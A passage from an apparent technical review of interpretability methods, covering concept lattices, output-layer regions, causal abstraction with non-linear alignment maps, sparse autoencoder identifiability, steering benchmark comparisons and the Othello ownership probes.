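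Xiong proves that such a lattice always exists, but standard theory guarantees one for any table of objects and yes-or-no attributes, including a random one. The evidence comes from comparing the lattice with WordNet, a dictionary that people organised into a hierarchy. Xiong had GPT-4o label the attributes of WordNet's concepts, then used a Fisher discriminant to find a direction for each attribute. In three models, these directions recovered the labels with F1 scores of 78–83% for animals, plants and food, and 70–75% for events and cognition. In Llama-3.1-8B, the resulting attribute profiles predicted which animal concepts include which others with an F1 of 77%, compared with 67% for a baseline that used averages and 47% for random directions.

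The evidence for meets and joins is weaker. Xiong's graded version of the meet takes the lower of the two concepts' scores for each attribute. Zebras have stripes and horses don't, so taking the lower score would drop stripes, but by definition the meet must keep them. That is closer to the rule for a join. In the examples, the meet of "horse" and "zebra" gives "horse", "pony" and "stallion", none of which is a kind of zebra.

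This account extends the linear hypothesis, since directions define all the boundaries. Its regions are always convex, so a region that contains two points also contains the straight line between them. In the earlier example, two attributes could enclose tigers and zebras in the band −1 ≤ *h*₁ − *h*₂ ≤ 1, which leaves out lions and cows. But if horses, which have no stripes, were at (0, 0), any intersection of half-spaces that contained both striped animals would also contain horses.

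### Regions fixed by the output layer

Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, take their regions from the weights of the last layer, so nobody has to choose how many there are. The model scores each token *j* as *wⱼ*·*h* + *bⱼ*, and the token's cell contains the activations for which its score is highest. Let *cⱼ* = *wⱼ*/2 and *νⱼ* = *bⱼ* + ‖*wⱼ*‖²/4. Then

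‖*h* − *cⱼ*‖² − *νⱼ* = ‖*h*‖² − (*wⱼ*·*h* + *bⱼ*)

The term ‖*h*‖² is the same for every token, so the token with the smallest value on the left has the highest score. The left side is the squared distance to a centre minus a weight, which mathematicians call the Laguerre distance. Each token's cell is convex, but a category such as "pet" is a union of cells, so it can have separate parts.

Ma and Wolfinger also use the weights to look for hierarchies. They claim that the cell of token *j* contains the cell of token *k* if *νⱼ* − *νₖ* − ‖*cⱼ* − *cₖ*‖² is positive, but the cells don't overlap, so one can't contain another. Suppose *wₖ* = (2, 0), *wⱼ* = (6, 0) and both constants are zero. The centres are then (1, 0) and (3, 0), the weights are 1 and 9, and the formula gives 9 − 1 − 4 = 4. But token *k* has the higher score only where *h*₁ < 0, and token *j* only where *h*₁ > 0. A positive value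 shows only that the centre of *k* is on *j*'s side of the boundary between them.

The score could still be a useful signal of hierarchy. In Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, it identified members of four categories with 59–88% accuracy, compared with 42–56% for Xiong's method. But the test compares a category's score for its members with its average score for random tokens. A measure of similarity could also pass this test, since "animal" is more similar to "dog" than to most words. A better test would check whether the score reflects that all dogs are animals but not all animals are dogs.

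Ma and Wolfinger extend the regions to earlier layers by finding which token the rest of the network would predict if the current position could no longer read from other tokens. They gave models a prompt that says Marseille and Lyon have swapped names, then asks which city the Louvre is in. Phi-2 never answered such questions about Paris correctly, but reading the region at layer 20 gave the right city 56% of the time, compared with 55% for an existing method called Patchscopes. On similar questions about Berlin, reading the region gave the right city 49% of the time, compared with 13% for Patchscopes.

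The labels for these regions come from the model itself, but they cover only single tokens, so concepts such as honesty or a tendency to flatter have no region of their own. Ma and Wolfinger haven't yet tested whether moving an activation between regions steers a model.

### Are the regions patches on a curve?

A set of flat patches can approximate any smooth manifold. For a circle of radius 1, seven straight segments can approximate it with a largest error of 0.05, and 14 can reduce that to about 0.01. With centres alone, the largest error is 0.45 for seven and 0.22 for 14. The mixture of factor analysers has both centres and local directions, so it can fit a continuous ring well, but it can also fit seven separate states. We therefore can't tell from a good fit whether the network has a ring or separate states.

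Some researchers use clusters to find manifolds. In *Beyond Scalars*, Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues (2024) define a concept in an image model as a manifold of any shape, then look for it by compressing the activations and grouping them by density. Their method requires a minimum cluster size, but not the number of clusters, to be set in advance. They warn that distance to a cluster's centre is misleading if the manifold isn't round. On this view, the cluster is a sample of points from the concept, and its centre may not mean much.

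The offsets in *From Directions to Regions* fit this view better than they fit a set of separate states. They distinguish meanings and are necessary for finding the position of an answer, whereas variation inside a region would be noise if only the region mattered. Some boundaries might still be real features of the network, since its output can stay almost constant and then change sharply.

Researchers could test this by moving activations between neighbouring centres and recording where the output jumps, then repeating this with mixtures that have more regions. If the jumps coincide with the mixture's boundaries at one value of *K*, and no new jumps appear at the extra boundaries for higher values, the network itself divides the space there. If the output changes smoothly across the boundaries at every *K*, the regions are only patches that the researcher chose.

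## Could any shape be made to fit any network?

A mixture with enough regions can describe almost any set of activations, and a flexible enough curve can pass through any set of points. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that a network uses the shape. Experiments that change the activations are a stricter test, because the output has to change in the way the shape predicts. But even this test becomes too easy to pass if researchers can choose any coordinates for the activations.

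### Swapping a value between two inputs

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes what a network computes. It requires that changing a variable in the algorithm have the same effect on the answer as changing the matching part of the network. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with a task from psychology. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The natural algorithm checks each pair for a match and compares the two results.

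A tiny network for this task, simplified from theirs, takes four inputs *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, each 0 or 1, and has four hidden neurons:

max(0, *a* − *b*), max(0, *b* − *a*), max(0, *c* − *d*), max(0, *d* − *c*)

If *a* and *b* match, the first two neurons are both 0; otherwise, one of them is 1. The last two neurons do the same for *c* and *d*. The network outputs "yes" if the first two neurons have the same sum as the last two.

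Suppose we suspect that the first two neurons store the result of the first check. An interchange intervention tests this by running the network on one input (the base), replacing those two neurons' values with the values they take on another input (the source), and letting the network finish.

| | Input | Hidden neurons | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | No |
| Source | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | No |
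| Base with the first two neurons from the source | | 1, 0, 1, 0 | Yes |

After the swap, both pairs count as different, so the algorithm's answer is "yes", and the network also answers "yes". A wrong hypothesis would fail on some swaps. If the first two neurons stored the value of *a*, taking them from the source 1, 1, 0, 0 should turn the base into 1, 0, 1, 0 and change the answer to "yes". But both neurons stay at 0 and the answer is still "no". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

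Trained networks rarely keep a variable in its own neurons. If two neurons hold *p* − *q* and *p* + *q*, neither contains *p* alone, but rotating the axes by 45° separates *p* from *q*. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a suitable rotation. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes each intervention as rotating the activations from two inputs, swapping the chosen subspace and rotating back. Geiger and colleagues report that a rotation was enough to find the three-step algorithm in a trained network, although no set of individual neurons worked.

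A rotation can only isolate variables stored in flat subspaces. To look for variables stored in curved shapes, researchers can replace the rotation with any invertible function *φ*, called an alignment map. They apply *φ* to both activations, swap some of the resulting coordinates and apply *φ*⁻¹.

### Why an unrestricted map always succeeds

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limits on *φ*, any network that solves a task matches any algorithm that solves it. The theorem has five conditions:

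- The inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as is true of texts and digital images.
- No two inputs have the same activation at any layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible answer.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
- The network already gives the right answers.

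These conditions are mild for large models. For example, Sutter and colleagues show that a transformer with random weights satisfies the second condition with probability 1, if we ignore rounding.

The proof constructs the map *φ*. In the simplest case, with one variable and one spare coordinate, *φ* could send the activation for input number *n* to (*n*, *n*). Each coordinate then identifies the input, so we can compute the value of the algorithm's variable from the first coordinate alone. Swapping the first coordinate of input 7 into input 3 gives (7, 3), which no input produces. These two numbers determine what the algorithm would answer for input 3 with the variable from input 7. So we can define *φ*⁻¹ to send (7, 3) to an unused activation from which the network gives that answer. An unused activation always remains, because uncountably many activations lead to each answer and there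 are only countably many pairs of inputs.

Such a map is a lookup table. The network contributes little beyond an activation for each answer, and the map determines which one to use. We could use the same method to recode the days of the week so that they lie on a straight line in alphabetical order, and every swap would still give the answer we wanted.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that an abstraction of a network still holds after the network is recoded with an invertible map, provided the interventions are recoded too. Successful swaps therefore can't tell us which coordinates are the natural ones. To identify those, we must first decide which transformations to allow, as we must when interpreting the angle between a probe and a steering vector.

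### Perfect scores on random networks

Sutter and colleagues also trained alignment maps. They compared individual neurons, rotations and reversible neural networks, which can bend the space but are easy to invert.

In a small network trained on the two-pairs task, the three-step algorithm could be found with rotations in the early layers, but accuracy was much lower in the third. With a reversible network as the map, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so the apparent difference between layers disappeared. The most complex map also reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights.

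The next tests used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. In a story about Juana and Kristi, the model should complete "Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The hypothesised algorithm first determines the order in which the names appear, then picks a name. Reversible networks, used to map this algorithm onto the models, scored 100% on randomly initialised models of every size. The two smallest models don't learn the task even when fully trained. The largest starts to learn it at about training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every earlier step.

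This goes beyond the theorem, which requires the network to solve the task. But nearly every swap creates a combination that no input produces. The map can send that combination to an activation that gives the right answer, and so solve the task in place of the network.

The clearest test uses networks whose algorithm is known. The formulas "(*P* and *Q*) or (*Q* and *R*)" and "*Q* and (*P* or *R*)" always give the same answer, but they have different intermediate results. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to store the first formula's intermediate results in its second layer, and another to store the second formula's. Rotations scored perfectly for the right formula, and about 75% and 65% for the wrong ones. When reversible networks replaced the rotations, these differences almost disappeared. The comparison favours rotations, because the researchers had trained the variables into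 individual neurons, but it shows that a flexible map can miss a real difference.

Flexible maps didn't always succeed. In the two-pairs task, accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map for an algorithm that stores a copy of the first object. A reversible network could fit this algorithm with over 99% accuracy on 1,000 training examples, but not on 1.28 million. The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but training may not find it. Geiger and colleagues treat this failure as a sign of how contrived the maps are, but training found maps for the other algorithms without much trouble.

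### Too strict or too loose

Researchers therefore face what Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma. A linear map can miss structure that the network uses, but researchers who allow any map will find structure everywhere. The theory of causal abstraction doesn't specify how flexible the map should be.

The first danger is real, at least in small networks. In the recurrent network that stores token positions in concentric layers, no rotation puts the position in a subspace of its own. Geiger and colleagues know of no causal variable that pretrained language models represent non-linearly. Like Olah, they count the circle of days as linear.

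Linear maps can also find structure that isn't there. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that they can imitate a variable by linking causally unrelated features. In one example, the subject's grammatical gender appears to control whether the verb is singular or plural. More flexible maps make such false findings more likely.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a layer holds (*c*, 0), where *c* is 0 or 1. Later layers ignore the first coordinate and receive *c* by another route. They output *c* plus twice the second coordinate. Suppose we then swap the component along the diagonal (1, 1) between two inputs, one with *c* = 0 and one with *c* = 1. The *c* = 0 input now has (0.5, 0.5) at this layer, and its output rises from 0 to 1. The *c* = 1 input has (0.5, −0.5), and its output falls from 1 to 0. Every such swap succeeds, although later layers don't use this layer's copy of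 *c*. The swap works by changing the second coordinate, which is normally zero.

Makelov and colleagues described illusions of this kind in 2024. Others have replied that these illusions may come from how researchers evaluate the interventions, and that whether the effects count as illusions depends on the definition of causality.

### Limits on the map and tests on new inputs

One response is to limit how complex the map can be. Researchers had the same debate about probes, because a complex enough probe can memorise labels. They proposed measuring how much a probe can memorise, or reporting its accuracy at each level of complexity.

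Applying the second idea to the largest Pythia model showed that simpler maps became sufficient as training progressed, and that the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's own accuracy on the task. This suggests that training produced a nearly linear representation. Sutter and colleagues share that intuition but say they can't justify it formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model did, so the maps may have computed part of the answer.

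Another response is to test the map on inputs it wasn't trained on. In the main language model experiment, the training and test sets shared names but no sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested on new names, even complex maps failed on the randomly initialised model. On the trained model, the non-linear map was still perfect and the linear one did reasonably well. A lookup table has no entry for a new name, so this is good evidence that the trained model has a reusable representation that the random one lacks.

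But the new inputs have to be new in a relevant way. In the two-pairs task, the test inputs were fresh random vectors, yet maps reached over 80% on a random network. In the experiment with two formulas, reversible networks fitted both formulas on fresh inputs. So a test can separate trained networks from random ones without showing which algorithm a trained network uses.

### What makes an algorithm a good explanation?

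Geiger and colleagues compare the theorem to older arguments in philosophy. Putnam and Searle argued that almost any physical object implements almost any program if "implementing" is defined loosely enough. Many philosophers replied that the object's parts must also have the right causal relations. Sutter and colleagues' result shows that this requirement isn't enough if any recoding is allowed.

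Geiger and colleagues are willing to accept the loose definition. A researcher with the right map can control the network in the way the algorithm specifies. But they deny that every such algorithm explains the network's behaviour.

They give the example of a circuit that checks whether the first pair matches and separately computes the final answer from all four objects in one step. No part of it checks the second pair. But the first check and the final answer together determine whether the second pair matches, so an invertible recoding turns the circuit into the three-step algorithm. However, setting the recoded variable for the first pair requires rewiring part of the circuit, because changing a stored value isn't enough.

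Geiger and colleagues argue that a good explanation should predict what the system does in new situations. If a child uses the three-step algorithm on shapes and faces and can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we would expect the child to succeed on pairs of arrows. The recoded circuit gives no reason to expect this. They also cite work by Huang and colleagues, who used linear maps to locate variables in language models, then used those variables to predict whether the models would succeed on variations of a task, such as one with prices in another currency.

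This standard allows curved representations, and Geiger and colleagues expect the right class of maps to depend on the system and the task. But matching swaps on the original examples is only a first step toward meeting the standard.

### What the available interventions can distinguish

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that what we can discover about a model depends on what we can do to it. They compare a magnetised iron filing with an ordinary one. The two filings look and weigh the same, but they respond differently to a magnet. Until someone tests a filing with a magnet, the possibilities that it is magnetised and that it isn't belong to the same equivalence class, a set of hypotheses we can't distinguish using the available evidence.

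They ask researchers to match each claim to the kind of evidence it needs. A probe that predicts refusal shows that the activations correlate with refusal. Getting more refusals after changing the activations shows that the change affects refusal on the prompts tested. Neither result shows what would have made the model refuse a particular prompt it answered, or that the same change would work on a new kind of attack.

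Swapping only whole days can't show whether the weekdays form a continuous ring or seven separate states, so the two shapes are in one equivalence class. Gupta and colleagues told them apart by steering gradually. What a method can recover also depends on how the data varies. Joshi and colleagues point out that if sentiment and topic always change together in the examples, a method that learns from those changes can't recover them as separate concepts.

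### When is a list of concepts unique?

Sparse autoencoders use only activations, without interventions or labels. In *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, Squires and Ravikumar (2026) ask when activations are enough to determine the concepts. They treat concepts as hidden variables that generate the activations. An explanation then specifies how often each combination of concepts occurs and how concepts turn into activations.

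Two explanations can predict exactly the same activations but differ on which concepts produced them. Suppose an activation takes only two values, *u* and *v*, equally often. The first explanation has two equally common concepts, one that always gives *u* and another that always gives *v*. In the second, concept *A* is present 75% of the time and gives *u* in two thirds of those cases and *v* in the rest, while concept *B* is present the other 25% of the time and always gives *v*. Both explanations predict *u* half the time. But when we observe *v*, we can be certain of the concept under the first explanation, while *A* and *B* are equally likely under the second.

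Squires and Ravikumar's main theorem describes which disagreements are possible in terms of the recodings that turn one explanation into another. After a recoding, the method must still allow both the distribution of the concepts and the way they produce activations. If only reorderings and rescalings meet both conditions, the activations determine the concepts up to order and scale. The theorem covers continuous, one-to-one relationships between concepts and activations, including some with noise.

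Suppose at most *s* concepts in a sparse dictionary are active at once, and each activation is a weighted sum of their atoms. A classical result is that the atoms are unique up to order and scale if every set of 2*s* atoms is linearly independent, meaning that no atom in the set is a weighted sum of the others. The condition involves 2*s* atoms because subtracting one description of an activation from another leaves a weighted sum of at most 2*s* atoms that equals zero. If the atoms are independent, all the weights in that sum must be zero, so the two descriptions are the same.

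The toy layer does not meet this condition. Its atoms are (2, 0) for film, (0, 2) for meal and (3, 4) for praise, and two can be active at once. "Wonderful film" is at (5, 4), which is film plus praise but also 2.5 times film plus 2 times meal. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random atoms would almost always meet the condition if only a few dozen were active at once.

The result also relies on the stronger assumption that every combination of *s* concepts occurs in the data, with a full range of strengths. Real text is unlikely to satisfy this. A circle of fixed radius doesn't, because its two coordinates are confined to the ring rather than filling the plane.

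Standard sparse autoencoders enforce sparsity and a linear decoder but neither of these conditions, so their solutions are not guaranteed to be unique, and two training runs can return different concepts. If the conditions held and both runs reproduced the distribution of activations exactly, the two lists of concepts would match except for order and scale. When the lists differ, at least one of these requirements has failed. Training may have stopped short of an exact fit, the atoms may be dependent, or the activations may not be sparse sums of this kind.

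When runs disagree, setting what looks like the same concept to zero can change the activation differently in each run, which is a practical problem for steering and unlearning. Agreement between runs doesn't prove that they're right, because they could share a wrong assumption. Squires and Ravikumar leave open what can be recovered when no explanation of the assumed form fits the activations.

### What a claim about a curve or region has to show

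To show that a concept is curved, researchers should decide, before seeing the results, how much the curve can bend. The curve should then predict the effects of interventions at values left out of the fit better than a flat shape with as many adjustable numbers. The same procedure should fail on a control, such as a network with random weights or a concept whose values are in shuffled order. If it succeeds there too, the method's flexibility explains the fit.

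Regions need similar checks, because a partition with one cell per training example can reproduce any labels. The boundaries should predict where the output changes for new kinds of input, and should do so better than an arbitrary partition with the same number of cells.

Wurgaft and colleagues' claim that Llama 3.1 8B represents ages along a curve meets only part of this standard. An equally flexible curve could pass through the same average activations in shuffled order, and their reverse test gave only a loose match for ages. A stricter test would fit the curve without the ages 30 to 39, then steer the model to the point where the curve places 35. If the model answered "35" there, but not halfway along the straight line from 29 to 41, the curve would have predicted a result that the researchers hadn't used to fit it.

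## Which conflicts come from the assumed shape, and which from other choices?

When two methods disagree about a concept, changing one choice at a time can show why. If the conflict disappears when only the assumed shape changes, while the data, labels, layer and strength of the intervention stay the same, then it comes from the shape. The other choices, such as the labels, can be tested in the same way.

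If either change alone removes the conflict, we can't use the comparison to choose between them and need other evidence, such as an intervention on the model. It is also hard to change only the shape, because a curve or a subspace usually has more parameters than a direction, and researchers often fit it with a different procedure or on different data.

### Do autoencoders steer worse than simple baselines?

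Sparse autoencoders did badly in *AxBench* (2025), a large comparison of steering methods by Wu, Arora and colleagues. It tested 500 concepts at each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from published descriptions of autoencoder atoms. For each concept, methods that need labels received 72 texts that a language model had written to include it and 72 ordinary texts.

Each method then steered the model's answers to ten everyday instructions, five for choosing the steering strength and five for testing. Another language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction, and how fluent it was. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a single zero makes the score zero, while ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. Telling the model to include the concept worked best. Autoencoder atoms did worse than mean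 differences at both steering and detection.

The assumed shape can't explain the gap between atoms and mean differences, because both methods add a multiple of one fixed vector. The methods differ in where that vector comes from. Researchers compute a mean difference from examples of the concept, but they take an atom from a list, where its description is usually based on the inputs that activate it.

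*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) argues that these descriptions often lead researchers to the wrong atoms. For each atom, the researchers listed the 20 tokens it would promote most if its vector went straight to the output layer. They gave each atom two scores. The input score is the share of the tokens that most activate the atom that are also on its list. The output score measures how likely the model is to continue the neutral prompt "In my experience," with a listed token when they amplify the atom.

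Few atoms had both a high input score and a high output score. One atom with an input score of 0.82 was active on the word "primary", but its output score was close to zero. When the researchers amplified it strongly, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". An atom for hair had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

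They then repeated the steering test on Gemma-2-9B, keeping only atoms with high enough output scores.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| LoRA (trains a small change to the weights) | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Mean difference | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Atoms, as reported by Wu and colleagues | 0.19 | 0.14 |
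| Atoms, rerun by Arad and colleagues without selection | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Atoms with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.47 |

The two- to threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues report is relative to the original benchmark. Compared with their own rerun, selection multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by only 1.2 at layer 31. Three quarters of the gain over the original benchmark at layer 31 came from some other difference between the original set-up and theirs. Steering strength is one possible cause, since their rule scales the push to the largest atom weight in the prompt.

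Removing an atom also removes its concept from the test, but the mean differences were still scored on all 500 concepts. The remaining concepts may be easier to steer with any method. Researchers could check this by scoring mean differences on only those concepts.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, changed the labels as well as the selection. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each post with its topics, such as "baseball". They measured the share of each post's tokens on which an atom was active, and matched the atom to the tag that this share predicted best. They kept up to 50 matches per forum and chose a strength for each atom from 20 values.

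In Gemma-2-9B, atoms from several forums steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though less well than prompting. Random atoms with their published descriptions scored about as low as in AxBench, which suggests that the gain came from the choice of atoms and labels rather than from the rest of the set-up. The selected atoms also beat random ones when both kept their published descriptions, so the new labels weren't the only cause. However, prompting also improved with the new labels, which suggests that the forum topics are easier concepts than the original ones, on which LoRA was scored.

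These two replies disagree about what makes an atom good for steering. Jørgensen and Hansen selected atoms by the inputs that activate them, yet the atoms steered well. They also required a minimum output score, but dropping this requirement made only a modest difference. One possible reason these atoms steered well is that an atom active throughout a post about baseball represents a topic, which affects many later words, while the "primary" atom mostly detects a single word.

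*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison by giving every method the same examples. It combines many atoms into one steering vector, weighting each atom by its average activity. In Llama-2-7B, the plain mean difference produced the intended sentiment in 45% of texts. A vector built from the atoms whose activity differed most between the two groups of examples reached 60%. Adding atoms with similar vectors, which may carry parts of the same concept, raised this to 63%. In Gemma-2-2B, the three results were 42%, 47% and 47%. All these methods add one fixed vector, so the differences come from how each method builds it.

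Ranking atoms by a statistical score doesn't find the best set either. Liu and colleagues kept the 50 highest-ranked atoms and drew another 50 at random from the next 100. Some of the resulting sets steered better than the 100 highest-ranked atoms.

The ranking of methods can reverse depending on the task and on whether the push fades or stays constant. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, steered Gemma-2-9B to answer in JSON, a data format, without requesting it in the prompt. The mean difference succeeded in 98% of cases and the best single atom in 44%. For lowercase answers, the rates were much closer, at 96% and 92%. On mathematics problems, an atom did better than the mean difference, but only when the push faded after the first few tokens. A constant push often made the model repeat one word.

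Steering results also depend on the layer. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), 2.7% of atoms at layer 20 of a 9-billion-parameter model didn't respond at any tested strength, compared with 46% at layer 36. A researcher who tested the same strengths only at layer 36 might conclude that autoencoders are bad at steering.

So selection, labels, task, layer and strength are enough to explain why atoms did so badly in AxBench. None of these studies tested whether concepts are directions. Prompting still scored about twice as high as the best selected atoms, and part of that gap could be because adding a single vector is the wrong kind of change.

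### Concepts with several values

Appapogu and colleagues come closer to testing shape. They compared ten methods on six concepts with many values (animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years), using one layer in each of four models. To test whether a shape covers a concept, they drew random points from the shape and moved activations part of the way towards them. If the shape represents animals, the model should then mention animals, and different points should produce different animals.

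The score adds a fourth rating, for diversity, to the three from AxBench. Diversity is high if the answers spread evenly over individual values, such as lion and owl, and over categories, such as mammals and birds. The table shows the average score over all concepts, out of 2.

| Method | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen-3.5-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direction (mean difference) | 1.04 | 0.74 | 1.10 | 1.14 |
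| Flat subspace from differences between classes | 1.59 | 1.26 | 1.22 | 1.45 |
| Round cloud around the concept's average | 1.39 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Several autoencoder atoms | 0.99 | 0.89 | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| Prompting | 0.98 | 1.61 | 1.71 | 1.75 |

The subspace beat the single direction in every model, but most of its advantage came from its position rather than its extra dimensions. The subspace was centred on the average activation for the concept, while the direction was a line through the origin. When the researchers moved the subspaces to the origin and changed nothing else, the scores fell in all four models. When they kept the centre and varied the number of dimensions from 1 to 16, the scores stayed roughly constant.

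The sampling procedure also puts the single direction at a disadvantage. The researchers drew the distance along each direction from a bell curve centred on zero, so about half the points on a line through the origin lie on the side away from the concept, whereas steering usually adds a positive multiple of the direction. In the toy layer, the point at −5 along the praise direction is (−3, −4). Moving "film" halfway towards it gives (−0.5, −2), which lowers its praise score from 1.2 to −1.9.

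Appapogu and colleagues also tried adding, and found that the answers often mentioned only a few values. This is a limit of the shape, since pushing further along an "animal" direction can make the text more about animals but can't specify which animal. However, the diversity rating is weak evidence about shape, because in Gemma-3-1B the round cloud scored the same as the subspaces (1.53) even though it uses no directions specific to the concept.

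The comparison also doesn't settle the dispute over autoencoders. The researchers selected atoms by how well their activity predicted the concept in the input, without checking how they affect the output. They also placed the atoms' span at the origin. Selecting atoms by output score and moving their span to the concept's average would show how much of the low score comes from these two choices.

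The days of the week allow the most direct test of a curve against a flat shape. The researchers fitted a closed curve through the average activations for the days and compared it with flat subspaces at the same layer. With all seven days included, the curve scored 1.93 in Gemma-3-27B, 1.71 in Llama and 1.73 in Qwen. The best flat methods scored 1.84, 1.81 and 1.72, but with some of the days withheld. When the researchers withheld days from the curve too, it scored 1.84, 1.69 and 1.64, which matched the best flat method in Gemma and was lower in Llama and Qwen.

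With equally incomplete data, the curve was therefore no better than a flat shape in any of these three models. This doesn't contradict the evidence that straight paths between days leave the circle, because the benchmark measures whether random points produce a good mixture of days, not whether an intermediate point produces the day in between. The sampling also differed, with points drawn evenly along the curve but from a bell-shaped cloud in the flat subspaces, so the shape wasn't quite the only difference.

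### Whose piece is it?

The Othello case began as evidence against linear representation. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a network to produce legal moves and tried to read the board from its activations. Non-linear probes predicted the board accurately, while linear probes did poorly. Linear probes trained to label pieces as black or white later reached 62–75% accuracy, and changing the labels to "mine" and "yours" raised this to 99%.

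"Mine" is a natural concept for this network because the rules are the same for both players. Whether a move is legal depends on which pieces belong to the player whose turn it is, whatever their colour.

A layer can represent "mine or yours" linearly without representing "black or white" linearly. Suppose it stores two numbers for each piece: *m*, which is 1 if the piece belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and *t*, which is 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. A piece is black when *m* and *t* have the same sign, so black pieces are where the striped animals were in the earlier example, and white pieces are where the plain ones were. The value of *m* separates "mine" from "yours", but no flat boundary separates black from white.

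The earlier accuracy of 62–75% suggests that linear probes learned little about colour. On average over a full game, about 46% of squares are empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every piece would score about 73%.

For ownership, which is linear in this network, the conflict between linear and non-linear probes came from the labels. For colour, which isn't linear, it came from assuming a linear shape. Changing only the labels removed the conflict, which is evidence for the first cause. Keeping the original labels and switching to a non-linear probe also removed it, which is evidence for the second.

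An intervention helps show which of the two the network uses. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda and colleagues controlled the network's moves with simple vector arithmetic on the ownership representation. This is a reason, independent of probe accuracy, to prefer ownership.

Probe accuracy depended less on the layer than on whether the labels recorded ownership or colour. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes for ownership reached 90.8% accuracy at the first layer and 99.5% by the sixth. Even the least accurate ownership probe was far more accurate than the best colour probe.

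Other architectures also represent the board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including Mistral and LLaMA-2. Without using labels, they matched the models' internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy, and they found that the models had learned similar features. This is evidence that models tend to represent the board, but the result for ownership and colour comes from the original network.

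### Does "three" have one direction?

A direction can also fail because it comes from only one kind of example. *Do vision models know that three is three?* studies ten changes, such as two to three, clean to dirty and young to old, in 46 image models. It examines each change in several visual settings, which for numbers are handwritten digits, raised fingers, rendered spheres and dots.

Within a setting, the researchers paired each image of two things with a similar image of three and took the difference between their activations. They measured the cosine between each difference and the average of the others. In 99.1% of cases, these cosines were significantly higher than for random pairs. When they compared the differences in one setting with the average from another, only 52.2% of cases passed the same test.

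The 99.1% is weak evidence because the difference between the two group averages is part of the difference between each pair, so almost any two groups with different averages would pass the test. The comparison across settings is more informative because it requires the averages to differ in a similar direction in each setting, such as digits and fingers.

How often a direction carried over depended on the concept. The direction carried over in 99.3% of cases for dog to horse, 46.9% for two to three and 18.3% for dry to wet. The researchers suggest that the visual cues for a dog stay similar in photographs and sketches, while three fingers and the digit 3 have little in common as images.

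Whether the two-to-three direction carried over between settings also depended on the model. It failed to carry over in 8 of 12 pairs of settings in one model trained to classify images, but carried over in all 12 in CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. Captions may help because the word "three" applies in every setting, but the models also differ in other ways.

In these experiments, the assumed shape was always one direction, and whether it worked depended on the images or the model. A direction from one setting may therefore not represent the concept in general, but the experiments don't show whether a larger shape would. Number could occupy a flat subspace that contains a separate direction for each setting, or the model could have several unrelated concepts that people all call "three".

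Researchers could distinguish these explanations by fitting a subspace to three of the settings and testing it on the fourth. If the subspace captured the change from two to three in the fourth setting, but a single direction fitted to the same images did not, the assumed shape would explain the failure. A subspace of the same size fitted to shuffled labels would be a useful control.

### Would another sample give the same direction?

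Even within one setting, a direction depends on the sample of texts used to compute it. Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) measured this for sentiment in English, Hausa and Yoruba in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*. In each language, native speakers wrote 100 pairs of messages covering 25 topics, with one pleased and one annoyed message in each pair. The researchers used ten topics to choose a layer and kept the other 15 for testing. They repeatedly split the test topics into two groups, computed a mean difference from each, and took the cosine between the two.

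Across four models, the cosine between the two directions for each language was 0.74–0.87 for English, 0.59–0.76 for Hausa and 0.10–0.40 for Yoruba. The languages kept this order in all 77 comparisons that could be completed with different choices of topics. Yet probes could predict sentiment in every language. In the smallest Gemma 4 model, the two Yoruba directions had a cosine of only 0.10, but a probe at the same layer was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

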